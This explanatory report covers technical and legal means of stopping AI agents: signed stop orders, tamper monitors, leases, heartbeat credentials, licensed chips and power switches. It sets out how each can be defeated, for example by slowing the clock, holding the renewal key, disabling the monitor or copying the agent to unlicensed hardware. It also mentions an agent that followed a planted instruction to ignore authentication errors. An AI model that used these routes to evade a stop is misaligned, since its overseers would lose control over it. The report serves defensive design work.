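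Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, a voluntary document that Perez also covers, comes closer to requiring a test. Developers following it must describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every endpoint. They could estimate that time, but would have to try the change to know it.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. In the incidents of AI harm that Perez analysed, the missing element was usually legal authority, but for agents and physical harms it was more often the technical means. Regular tests would let a company discover that the means were missing before an incident occurred. For that to work, a law would need to specify how often the company must test and whether a signature check is enough. If a company demonstrated the stop once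 before release and did not test it for the next two years, the average refusal rate over that period would be nearly 10% at the failure rate assumed above.

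## Detecting tampering and deciding how to respond

Even frequent tests leave gaps in which someone could break the verifier unnoticed. A monitor, a separate program that keeps reading the verifier's settings and logs, can detect the change without waiting for the next test order. It can also narrow down which part has failed.

### What the monitor measures

The table lists what a monitor could measure for the agent that is deleting customer records. The thresholds are examples.

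| Part | What the monitor measures | What it compares this with | What counts as an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted keys and quorum | A hash of the stored keys and of the number k | The hash of the version that the signers last approved | Any difference |
| Clock | The verifier's time | The monitor's own clock | A gap of more than 60 seconds |
| Certificates | The earliest expiry date in each signer's chain | Today's date | Fewer than 30 days left |
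| Rejected orders | The signature and failure code of each refused order | The monitor's own copy of the signers' public keys | A refused order whose signature fits a known operator's key |
| Authorization service | Errors, timeouts and refusals | The current on-call list | Three failures in a row, or one refusal of someone on the list |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single byte. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue recommends comparing a device's hashes with those from a known valid state, especially after a restart or the loading of a new program. But if the verifier already holds a wrong key for one engineer when the company records the reference hash, every later comparison will match despite the error. Each signer should therefore send a test order that the verifier accepts before the company records the reference hash.

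The clock threshold is well below the five minutes at which orders start to fail. If the verifier's clock gains one second a day, the alarm comes after about 60 days and leaves roughly 240 days to correct it. A sudden jump of an hour would make orders fail immediately, so the monitor has to check the clock often. The 30 days for certificates must cover the slowest renewal, including the time needed to reach offline machines.

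Rejected orders need more interpretation, because a forged order and a genuine one checked against the wrong key both produce INVALID_SIGNATURE. The monitor can tell them apart by checking the signature against its own copy of the engineer's public key. If the signature is valid, the order was signed with her key, and the verifier's record of that key is probably wrong. If the code is REPLAY, the monitor can look for the order's identifier among those the verifier has already accepted. If it is there, the order is probably a real replay, and if not, a wrong clock is more likely. This alarm comes late, since the engineer may already be trying to stop the agent, but she learns at once that she needs to try another method.

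Single errors from the authorization service are too common to be worth an alarm. If the monitor queries the service every minute and one query in 1,000 fails at random, it records more than one failure a day. Three independent failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand years. Real outages produce long runs of failures, so waiting for three in a row filters out most random errors and delays the alarm by about three minutes.

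### MITRE's rules for changed credentials

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Change Credential* (2025) gives four rules for detecting the kind of lockout that hit the water utilities. The Windows rule flags cases where someone outside the authorized group changes the password of an industrial service and logins from that service immediately start failing. The rule for controllers flags a command from an unapproved source that changes the access code, after which the device rejects connections from legitimate equipment. The rule for network devices also combines an unauthorized change with failed access, while the Linux rule relies on the unauthorized change alone.

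Either event alone has many innocent explanations. The security office may have replaced a key without filing the paperwork, or an engineer may have used an old smart card. Suppose a company has 10 undocumented key changes and 50 failed logins a year, all harmless and at random times. Alarms on each would produce 60 false alarms a year. If the monitor instead requires a failed login within an hour after a change, the expected number of coincidences is

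10 × 50 / 8,760 ≈ 0.06 a year,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. That is about one false alarm in 18 years.

The two events aren't always independent, because an honest administrator who mistypes a key causes both. But for a stop-order verifier, this is hardly a false alarm, because the mistake blocks the engineer's orders just as sabotage would.

MITRE leaves the length of the window to the company. A full day would catch consequences that take longer to appear, but in this example it would also raise coincidences to more than one a year. Stop orders are a bigger problem because months may pass between the change to the trust list and the next genuine order, so the failure that should complete the pair comes far too late. The monitor can solve this by requesting a test order from each affected signer as soon as the list changes.

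All four rules share a filter for planned work. The monitor raises an alarm only if it cannot attribute the change to an authorized source for that device, and the change either falls outside an approved maintenance window or has no matching change record. In symbols,

alarm = U ∧ (W ∨ R),

where U means an unattributable source, W means outside the window, R means no matching record, and ∨ means "or". Where the data allow, the monitor should also look for an actual effect on the device. An intruder who changes a key during Sunday's maintenance still triggers the alarm if no record covers that change.

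The filter misses changes made through an authorized account, including those made by an AI agent with administrator rights. It would also have missed a mistake like the one in 2021, when Microsoft's own system removed the key. When a trust list changes, a company can reasonably use the filter to decide whether to wake somebody at night, but it should send the test orders after every change, planned or not. The company must also protect the filter's settings, because an attacker who can add a name to the list of authorized administrators can switch off the alarm for that person. MITRE doesn't give error rates for these rules, so a company would have to measure them on its own systems.

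### Public logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Website owners have a similar problem, because any certificate authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for their site without telling them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of issued certificates. A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp. Many browsers reject certificates that lack these timestamps, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

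The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. Suppose a log has four entries. The server calculates a hash of each, combines the first two hashes and the last two, then combines the two results into a single hash called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the server supplies the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. For a log with a million entries, such a proof takes only about 20 hashes. A similar proof of at most 21 hashes shows that the current log begins with an unaltered copy of an older version.

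Laurie and colleagues note that the method works for any data. A company could log every change to its trust lists, and its verifiers could reject any new list that lacks a log's timestamp. Every signer could then see who had been added or removed.

The log proves that the company published a change, but not that the change was right or that a particular verifier is using the new list. Someone who edits the list directly on one machine leaves no entry in the log. A dishonest operator can also show different versions of the log to different people. The signers can detect this by using a channel the operator doesn't control to compare the roots they have received.

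Someone also has to read a log for it to be useful. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders in September 2025, even though it runs a log itself and a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates.

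In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits, "We failed three times." Its warning service didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, it didn't filter out enough routine certificates, and Cloudflare hadn't turned it on for all its own domains because it produced too many alerts. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It called the discovery lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, since most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged.

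Customers had the same problem with unnecessary warnings. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti quote one who switched the warnings off after getting too many about normal renewals. Cloudflare now records a hash of each new public key before it requests the certificate. When a certificate appears in a log, the service looks up its key and sends no warning if Cloudflare created the key. An earlier attempt to match certificates using a different value failed because Cloudflare's ordering system could calculate that value only after the certificate was finished, and by then the first log entry had already triggered a warning.

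Recording a new key's hash before adding the key to a trust list would also work better than a maintenance window, because the alarm would ignore only the addition of that key instead of every change made during the window. For a planned removal, the record would identify the key to be removed. Adding to these records should require the signers' approval, or an intruder could record the planned sabotage beforehand and avoid the alarm.

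### Signed reports from the machine itself

Remote attestation lets a monitor check which software and settings a machine is actually using, which a log can't show. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how it works. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory calculates a hash of the program that loads next. That program hashes the operating system, which can then hash the verifier and its trust list. A protected part of the hardware signs the hashes with a key that ordinary software can't read. The monitor checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values for the approved versions. It also sends a random challenge so that nobody can replay an old report.

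A correct attestation report shows that the approved software and settings were present when the machine measured them, but someone could change them a second later. The measurements may also be much older than the signature, because a machine can store values from start-up and sign them on request. If the verifier rereads its trust list every hour, the machine has to measure the list every hour too. Attestation can't show that the approved software works, or that the network and authorization service do.

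The report can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. An attacker with the key could run a different verifier and still produce a report that the original was intact. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted such keys from systems with Intel processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access. An AI agent that can only run software couldn't carry it out on its own, but a technician in the data centre might be able to.

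Logs, attestation and test orders find different faults.

| Fault | Public log of changes | Attestation | Test order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security office removes the wrong key through the normal process | Visible to anyone who reads the log | Missed if the office also updates the reference values | Found if the affected engineer signs |
| Someone edits the trust list on one machine | Missed | Found at the next measurement | Found if an affected engineer signs |
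| The approved software refuses genuine orders because of a bug | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Someone installs software that accepts only test orders | Missed | Found | Missed |

The case in the last row is the best reason to take the extra trouble of attestation. Software that recognizes test orders can pass every test, but its hash differs from the approved version's.

### The certificate that Equifax did not renew

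Monitors can also fail. Equifax, a US company that collects people's credit histories, had a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of attack. In May 2017, attackers entered through a website where people could dispute errors in their records. They ran about 9,000 database queries and took the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections. The device should have inspected those connections, but it needed a valid certificate to do so, and the certificate had expired. According to *Data Protection*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the encrypted traffic passed through uninspected.

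The attack lasted about 76 days. On 29 July, an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate, inspection resumed, and signs of the intrusion became visible. The company eventually counted 148 million affected people.

Official accounts differ on how long the certificate had been out of date. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the House Oversight Committee's summary of an investigation by Republican staff, gives 19 months without a renewal. Either way, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic at any point in the attack. The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

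Equifax's website kept working because traffic was let through uninspected, so customers had no reason to complain. Blocking the traffic would have exposed the fault within minutes but taken the service down. For a monitor that stop orders pass through, letting messages through is the better choice. MITRE ATT&CK advises industrial companies not to let intrusion prevention disrupt control or safety messages. Equifax's more serious omission was that nothing drew attention to the fact that inspection had stopped. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Tech Monitor, argued that companies need a process for noticing when they receive no intrusion alerts.

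### Keeping the monitor separate

A monitor should not depend on anything whose failure it is supposed to detect. If stop orders and the monitor's reports rely on the same intermediate certificate, both stop working when it expires. If the verifier and the monitor get the wrong time from the same server, both clocks shift together, so comparing them won't expose the error. If the stop order and the warning travel over the same network, one cut cable can block both. Google's June 2025 outage also took down the company's incident reporting.

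Different people should administer the verifier and the monitor, because an intruder who steals an account with access to both machines can break the verifier and switch off the alarm. An agent with an incentive to interfere with the verifier would have the same incentive to disable the monitor, so it should have no account on the monitor. A small company without enough staff for two teams could pay an outside firm to receive the alarms, as long as no single person at the company can cancel them.

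Suppose the verifier and the monitor are each broken 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are broken 0.01% of the time. If one verifier failure in ten has a cause that also disables the monitor, both are broken about 0.11% of the time, or about eleven times as often.

Even a separate monitor can fail, so missing reports from it must count as an alarm. It could send a signed report every minute to a receiver in another building, which would alert the engineer after three missing reports. The reports should show that the monitor can still detect a fault, not just that it is running, because Equifax's device could presumably have reported that it was running throughout the attack. To test the monitor, the company could keep a spare verifier with a deliberately wrong key and require the monitor to report that key every day. If that daily report doesn't arrive, something is wrong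 with the monitor.

### How much time there is

Detecting a broken verifier helps only if somebody can still act on it. The condition is

detection time + decision time + time to stop < time until serious harm.

Suppose the agent starts deleting 500 records a minute that it should keep, at the moment someone breaks the verifier. The company can restore only the first 20,000 from a temporary store, so it has 40 minutes to stop the agent before losses become permanent. The monitor takes a reading every five minutes and raises an alarm after two bad readings in a row, which takes up to 10 minutes. The engineer needs 15 minutes to answer and 10 to decide, and stopping the agent by a route that avoids the verifier takes another 8. The total could reach 43 minutes, in which case the company would permanently lose 1,500 records.

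Taking readings every minute cuts detection time to 2 minutes and the total to 35, which is just short enough. But if the engineer is asleep and takes 25 minutes to answer instead of 15, the total rises to 45. The company should use the slowest plausible time for each step, because a total based on average times can look safe even if the response would be too slow on many nights.

Decisions can take far longer than this. Cloudflare received a report about the Fina certificates at 04:50 on 2 September 2025, but staff misjudged the importance of that report and a second one. The company declared an incident more than 31 hours after the first report. Microsoft was blocking the certificates on its systems within about nine and a half hours of that declaration.

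If the agent could delete 10,000 records a minute, the company would have two minutes to respond, which is too short to wait for a person. The company would have to limit the agent's speed in advance or let the monitor act on its own.

### Choosing a response

An alarm about the verifier means that a stop order might fail if someone needed one, but it is not evidence that the agent is doing anything wrong. Some responses cause more disruption than others when no emergency follows.

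| Response | When it takes effect | Cost if the alarm is false | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | After the engineer finds and repairs the fault | Some of the engineer's time | Everything |
| Restrict the agent | Within seconds, if automatic | Slower work | Limited harm |
| Use a second stop path | Minutes after a person decides | A false stop | Nothing, if the path reaches every copy |
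| Stop automatically | Within seconds | A false stop | Nothing, if the stop reaches every copy |

Investigation alone is reasonable for a certificate that expires in 30 days. It is also the only response that finds the cause. Equifax's investigators could reconstruct the theft because the attackers had not erased the logs. The engineer should therefore copy the verifier's logs to another machine before repairing anything.

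Restricting the agent gives the company more time to stop it, even if the monitor and the engineer are no faster. Suppose the alarm automatically cuts the deletion limit from 500 records a minute to 100. With the original 10-minute detection, the agent deletes 5,000 records before the alarm. The decision and the stop take another 33 minutes, in which it deletes 3,300 more. The total of 8,300 is well under the 20,000 the company can restore. The database must enforce the limit, because a limit in the agent's own instructions works only if the agent cooperates. Birkholz and colleagues similarly suggest reducing access for a machine that can't show it is in a good state.

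For a confirmed fault, the earlier cost figures help in deciding whether to restrict the agent or stop it fully. If emergencies happen about once a year and the repair takes three days, the chance of an emergency during the repair is about 0.8%. A blocked stop costs $2 million, so the expected loss is about $16,000, which is more than the $10,000 cost of stopping the agent. For a one-day repair, the expected loss is about $5,500, so keeping the agent running is cheaper. The calculation ignores any extra cost of a longer stop. It also fails for sabotage, because someone who has just broken the verifier may well expect a stop order soon. An unexplained change to the trust list is therefore a much stronger reason to stop the agent than an expired certificate.

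Automatic stopping is the fastest response, but it gives attackers another way to stop the agent. Suppose the monitor stops the agent whenever the verifier rejects an order that names a known engineer. Anyone who can send messages to the verifier can put an engineer's name on an order and attach a meaningless signature. The verifier correctly rejects the order, but the monitor then stops the agent. Each false stop costs the company $10,000, and the attacker can cause another after every restart without having a key. After a week of this, the company may switch off automatic stopping, and the attacker could then break the verifier without triggering a stop.

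The monitor should stop the agent automatically only on evidence that is hard to produce without breaking the verifier. An unapproved change to the trust list meets that standard if the verifier then refuses a test order signed with a valid key. An attacker who causes both has blocked at least one signer, so stopping the agent is the right response. A refused order should count as evidence only if its signature verifies against the monitor's own copy of the engineer's key and its identifier has not been used before.

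The watchdog that Birkholz and colleagues describe is a milder automatic response. This timer in protected hardware restarts a machine if fresh reports of its good condition stop arriving, and is meant to defeat malware that prevents restarts. Restarting only the verifier would leave the agent running and could clear some faults. But it wouldn't repair a trust list that someone had changed on disk, and an attacker who blocks the reports could keep the verifier restarting.

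Missing reports from the monitor are also easy to cause, since one cut cable is enough. They should trigger a restriction on the agent and a call to wake the engineer before anything stops. But the restriction can't last indefinitely if nobody answers. In the example, the agent has already deleted 5,000 records when the restriction takes effect and needs another 150 minutes to delete the remaining 15,000 that the company can restore. Since stopping takes 8 minutes, an automatic stop has to begin no later than 142 minutes after the alarm.

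## Designs that stop the system when verification is lost

An automatic stop still depends on a monitor detecting that something is wrong. A simpler arrangement is to let the agent run only while it keeps receiving permission. The company stops the agent by withholding the next permission, and any fault that keeps permission from arriving or being verified also stops it.

Railways have used this principle since the nineteenth century. Automatic air brakes stay off only while a pipe running the length of the train keeps its pressure, so they come on if a hose bursts. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the whole train.

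In software, a lease serves the same purpose as the air pressure. The lease must pass every one of the verifier's checks, and failing any of them now stops the agent instead of leaving it running. If a certificate expires in March, the agent stops then, when nothing else is wrong. This is a false stop, but the company learns of the fault within minutes instead of during an emergency in October.

### One lease, from issue to expiry

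Suppose the agent moving customer records runs on 15-minute leases. A supervisor, a small program that the agent can't alter, requests permission from a renewal server to start the agent. The request contains the name of this copy of the agent and a random challenge. If nobody has withdrawn the agent's permission, the server signs a lease containing the same name and challenge, along with the lease's duration. The supervisor checks the lease and starts the agent.

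The supervisor requests a new lease every five minutes. If it gets no reply, it keeps trying while the agent continues working under the old lease. When that lease expires, the supervisor halts the agent without needing a message.

To stop the agent, the engineer tells the renewal server to issue no more leases. But this instruction is itself a stop order. If the server accepts it only with a valid signature, a wrong key or clock can block it, and the server will keep issuing leases. The engineer therefore needs a way to shut down the server without any verification, such as unplugging it. That is easier than unplugging the agent, because the server is one small machine in a known place. Shutting down the server also stops every other agent that gets its leases there.

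*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a working system for AI agents that run simulations on supercomputers. Every process in a job has a supervisor that regularly sends a heartbeat, a short signed message reporting whether the machine's security hardware has detected tampering. A group of coordinating computers answers each clean heartbeat with a new lease. The supervisor checks ten times a second whether the lease is still valid. It pauses the process when the lease lapses, resumes it when a new one arrives, and kills it if the hardware reports tampering.

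The supervisor counts the lease's duration from when it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin. If it counted from the lease's arrival, an attacker could give the agent ten extra minutes by delaying the lease for ten minutes.

Enforcement is hard to get right. In a staged attack on an early version, 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors had been killed. Metere changed how the system groups processes, so that the software that launched the job ends the supervisors and simulation processes together. In each of twelve later attacks, the system refused or stopped work. Metere's company, which develops the system, ran these tests itself.

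A supervisor on the agent's machine is only as secure as that machine. The company can add a check elsewhere by having the database require a valid lease before every deletion. Once the lease expires, the agent can't delete records, even if its program is still running.

### How long a lease should last

A 15-minute lease renewed every 5 minutes survives any outage shorter than 10 minutes. In the worst case the outage begins just before a renewal, when the current lease is five minutes old and has ten left. If L is the length of the lease and R the time between renewals, the agent survives any outage shorter than

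L − R,

and runs for at most L after the last renewal, plus any clock error. The table applies this to the agent that wrongly deletes 500 records a minute, of which the company can restore 20,000.

| Lease and renewal interval | Survives any outage shorter than | Longest run after the last renewal | Records deleted in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, renewed every minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 2,500 |
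| 15 minutes, renewed every 5 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 7,500 |
| 60 minutes, renewed every 5 | 55 minutes | 60 minutes | 30,000 |

The hour-long lease could cost the company 10,000 records for good. At this rate of deletion no lease should last longer than 40 minutes.

If the connection fails for more than 10 minutes four times a year, the 15-minute lease causes up to four false stops a year. The shorter outages don't always stop the agent. For example, a 12-minute outage has a 40% chance of stopping it, since the outage would have to begin in the last two minutes of the five-minute interval between renewals.

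At $10,000 each, four false stops cost $40,000 a year. A blocked stop costs $2 million, so the lease pays for itself if it prevents at least one every 50 years, or 2% of genuine orders at one emergency a year. A verifier that the company tests only once a year blocks about 5% of genuine orders, which justifies the lease. With weekly tests and three-day repairs, the figure falls to 0.18%, and random faults alone don't justify it. The lease is then worth having only if sabotage is common enough, and nobody has a reliable rate for that.

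Pausing the agent instead of shutting it down changes this result, because its work stays in memory. If each pause costs $500, four pauses a year cost $2,000, and the lease is worth its cost even for the company that tests weekly.

A failed renewal server stops every agent it serves, so a company with a hundred agents could have a hundred false stops at once. Several servers can share the job toduplicate it. In Metere's system, three out of four coordinators must approve each step, so one can crash without pausing the processes. With only two or three coordinators, all must agree, so one crash eventually pauses every process. This happened in a trial when a new coordinator joined before its software was ready.

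### Heartbeats for agents and their sub-agents

Sub-agents can keep working after someone stops the agent that created them. Today they often carry access tokens that remain valid for up to an hour after the parent is stopped. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that work only while the parent agent keeps sending heartbeats.

In this scheme, the parent signs a new heartbeat every 10 seconds, containing the number of the current 10-second period. When a sub-agent wants to use a tool, the tool sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat. The tool checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent, and uses its own clock to reject one that is more than 30 seconds old. It already holds the parent's public key, so it doesn't need to contact a central service. After the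 parent stops, its sub-agents can go on using tools for at most

W + h + ε,

where W is the greatest age allowed, h the time between heartbeats and ε the clock error. With these settings the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

Deochake also tested the scheme on five language-model agents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent stopped, and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent followed a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on, but the tools rejected all ten of its calls.

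Lost messages cause false refusals. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, tools refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Giving sub-agents three heartbeats in advance cut this to 0.01%, but it also lets them keep working longer after the parent stops. Sending each heartbeat by two routes achieved the same improvement without that drawback.

The scheme doesn't stop the parent. If the migration agent is deleting the wrong records, it will keep sending heartbeats until somebody shuts it down, which Deochake assumes is possible. A company could put its own renewal server at the top of the hierarchy so the migration agent also needs heartbeats.

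Like revocation, expiry doesn't stop jobs that are already in a queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that a credential may also have been used to create another token before it expired. Copying an agent can also multiply its permissions. In their example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors, and if each inherits the full permission, the pair can spend 200. A lease should therefore name one running copy, and a copy restored from a backup should have to apply for its own lease.

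### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers want to build the lease into the processors that AI systems run on. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed chips that work only with a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version for existing chips that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps within a year, if the chips have certain common security features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes using such licences as an international "pause button", since governments could halt large training runs by declining to renew the licences.

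Petrie prefers licences to a stop signal because there is no reliable way to send "off" to a chip in an unknown place that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet. In Petrie's design, each of the thousands of small circuits on a chip keeps an allowance, which is zero when the power comes on. A valid licence raises the allowance, every operation lowers it by one, and at zero the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of these circuits without damaging the logic beside them, whereas breaking a single check is enough to defeat a signed stop order.

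Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the licence keys, the chips would be permanently disabled, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

Licensed chips of this kind are still years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop sufficiently secure chips, and Ansari cites a further four years for them to become widespread. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely, because many states would refuse to depend on hardware that a foreign authority could switch off.

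### Where an attacker would aim instead

Someone who wants to keep the agent running can no longer do so by breaking a signature check, but can by slowing the clock. If the supervisor's timer runs at half speed, a 15-minute lease lasts half an hour, and if the timer stops, the lease never ends. Ordinary clock error hardly matters, since typical quartz drift of 20 parts per million is about 0.02 seconds in 15 minutes. A lease that ends at a stated time of day is more vulnerable, because setting the clock back an hour extends it from 15 minutes to 75. In Deochake's tests, a tool whose clock was 30 seconds behind accepted old heartbeats for 70 seconds instead of 40. Petrie's circuits avoid this weakness by counting operations instead of time.

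An attacker with the renewal key can extend the lease forever. The key is also harder to protect than an engineer's signing key, because renewing every five minutes takes 288 signatures a day. No person will sign that often, so the key has to be available to a server that is always running. An intruder who controls the server can renew the lease without copying the key.

As one compromise, people can sign a permit each morning that lets the server issue leases for that day only. A stolen server key is then useless after a day, unless the signers unknowingly approve it again. If three of five people must sign and each is available 95% of the time, too few will be available about once every two and a half years, causing a false stop.

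The attacker can also move the work to hardware that needs no lease, such as a rented server in another country or a chip made before licensing began. Ansari notes that customers turned away by one cloud provider can go to another in a less regulated jurisdiction. The lease check in the company's database still helps, because a copy of the agent running elsewhere can't delete the database's records without a lease.

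US legislators are considering a more limited control, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it is one of three chip-security bills that may become part of the Senate's defence bill. Knowing a chip's location would help inspectors find unlicensed machines, but wouldn't stop those machines from running.

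### A switch that needs no signature

A second stop path should share as little as possible with the first. Factories usually use a safety circuit, which needs no keys, clocks or certificates. A small current flows in a loop through every emergency button on the machine and holds a heavy switch closed against a spring. If someone presses a button, a wire is cut or the supply fails, the current stops, the spring opens the switch, and the machine loses power.

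This design can still fail, because the contacts of the heavy switch may weld together and keep the power on after the spring has released. Engineers therefore often put two switches in series and use a circuit that prevents a restart unless both have opened.

In a data centre, the equivalent is a power switch for the machines that run the agent. It must sit between the backup batteries and the machines, or the batteries will keep the agent running. The machines must also stay off when power returns, since many servers restart by themselves. A power strip that staff control through a web page doesn't qualify, because it needs a network and a password.

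A cover over the switch prevents accidental use, and a locked room keeps out strangers. Unlike an escalator's stop button, the switch doesn't have to be accessible to everyone, as long as somebody with access is always nearby.

The switch stops only the machines it powers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that companies can turn off individual servers, but that powerful AI systems run on many machines and have "no single plug to pull". A switch may also stop other customers' work on the same machines. Legal stops can also affect more than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez writes that the company couldn't separate its users by nationality and had to withdraw the models from everyone.

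### Two paths that fail together

The signed stop order and the power switch can share causes of failure, just as a verifier and its monitor can. If p is the failure rate of each path and β the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the result is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. Shared causes account for more than 90% of that total.

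| Arrangement | Chance that every path fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent paths | 0.01% |
| Two paths, 10% of failures shared | 0.11% |
| Two paths, 5% of failures shared | 0.06% |
| Three paths, 10% of failures shared by all three | 0.10% |

Adding a third path with the same weakness barely reduces the risk, while halving the shared failures nearly halves it. The company should therefore look for anything that could disable both paths before it pays for another.

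Door locks are easy to overlook. If the lock on the switch room depends on the same log-in service as the signed stop order, one failure blocks both the order and access to the switch. A mechanical key in a sealed box on site would avoid that. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage also broke the internal tools that engineers would normally have used to repair it, so the company sent people to the data centres, where physical security delayed them.

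People can also be a common cause of failure. If the only technician with access to the switch is also the only engineer on call, one missed phone call makes both paths fail. The 10% in the example is an assumption, and a company can estimate its own figure only by tracing what each path depends on.

### When stopping is dangerous

The company with the customer records loses some time and money if a false stop occurs, but a false stop in a hospital could kill a patient. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against kill switches in NVIDIA's processors, and points out that the processors run in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar. NVIDIA has a commercial interest, but the objection is sound for these uses, because an expired licence shouldn't blank an air-traffic controller's radar screen.

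Suppose a system controls a patient's ventilator, and a false stop does as much harm as a blocked one. The 15-minute lease could cause four harmful stops a year, but with one emergency a year and weekly tests, it would prevent only one blocked stop about every 550 years. Likewise, a flight-control computer can't safely halt in mid-air, and a grid controller that shut down power stations whenever it lost contact could turn a communications fault into a blackout. The EU's AI Act offers little help because, as Perez notes, it doesn't settle what counts as the "safe state" in which a system must halt.

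Reduced operation is a middle option, in which the system loses its most dangerous powers when the lease expires but keeps the ones that people depend on. The ventilator could hold its last safe settings and sound an alarm for a nurse. The grid controller could keep power stations at their present output and leave changes to human operators.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes continuously adjusting an agent's powers to match the evidence that it can use them safely. If a crash makes market conditions unlike those in which a company tested its trading agent, the agent might get lower limits, need human approval for each trade, or be allowed only to make recommendations. It can regain its powers when there is again enough evidence that it can use them safely. A trade approved under the old limits but still waiting in a queue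 needs new approval. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, so the results provide little evidence about other uses.

Metere's system always allows reversible actions but requires a current lease for irreversible ones. A program can check with the supervisor before taking an irreversible step, which lets it finish safely instead of being paused halfway through writing a file. The company could set two limits for the migration agent. After 15 minutes without a renewal, the database would reject deletions but the agent could keep copying records, so a half-hour outage would only delay the deletions. After two hours without a renewal, the agent would stop entirely.

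The reduced mode must be too weak to do the harm that the stop was meant to prevent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip with an expired licence could either shut down or run at reduced capacity. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. That would cripple a single stolen chip, but 10,000 stolen chips could still have the combined capacity of 100 licensed ones. An attacker can also force a system into its reduced mode by cutting the connection, so people must be able to tolerate that mode for as long as a repair takes.

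### Three designs compared

The table compares the designs for the agent that deletes customer records. It assumes that the signed order and the power switch each fail 1% of the time and share 10% of their failures.

| | Signed stop order, fail-secure | 15-minute lease | Signed stop order and power switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked stops | 1% of genuine orders | Rare if the timer, key and enforcement are intact, but the stop can come 15 minutes late | About 0.11% of emergencies |
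| False stops | Forged or replayed orders and signers' mistakes | Up to four a year from outages, plus any faults in the renewal system | Forged or replayed orders, mistakes and misuse of the switch |
| To keep the agent running, an attacker must | Break any one check or cut the connection | Slow the timer, control renewals, disable the enforcement or move the work | Defeat both paths, or a cause they share |
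| To stop the agent, an attacker must | Forge or replay an order | Cut the connection for 10 to 15 minutes | Forge or replay an order, or reach the switch |

The fail-secure design suits systems where a false stop is the greater danger, as long as the company tests it often and has another way to intervene. A lease is better where the connection is reliable and a stop does little harm. The power switch works only if the company knows where the agent is running and has someone there.

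These designs also work together. The company with the customer records could use a signed order to stop the agent within seconds, and a lease to end the deletions within 15 minutes if the order fails. It would use the power switch if both failed, for example because an intruder had damaged the verifier and taken over the renewal server. If the agent has also copied itself to a machine elsewhere, the switch can't stop that copy, but the database will reject its deletions once the company cuts off the intruder's leases.
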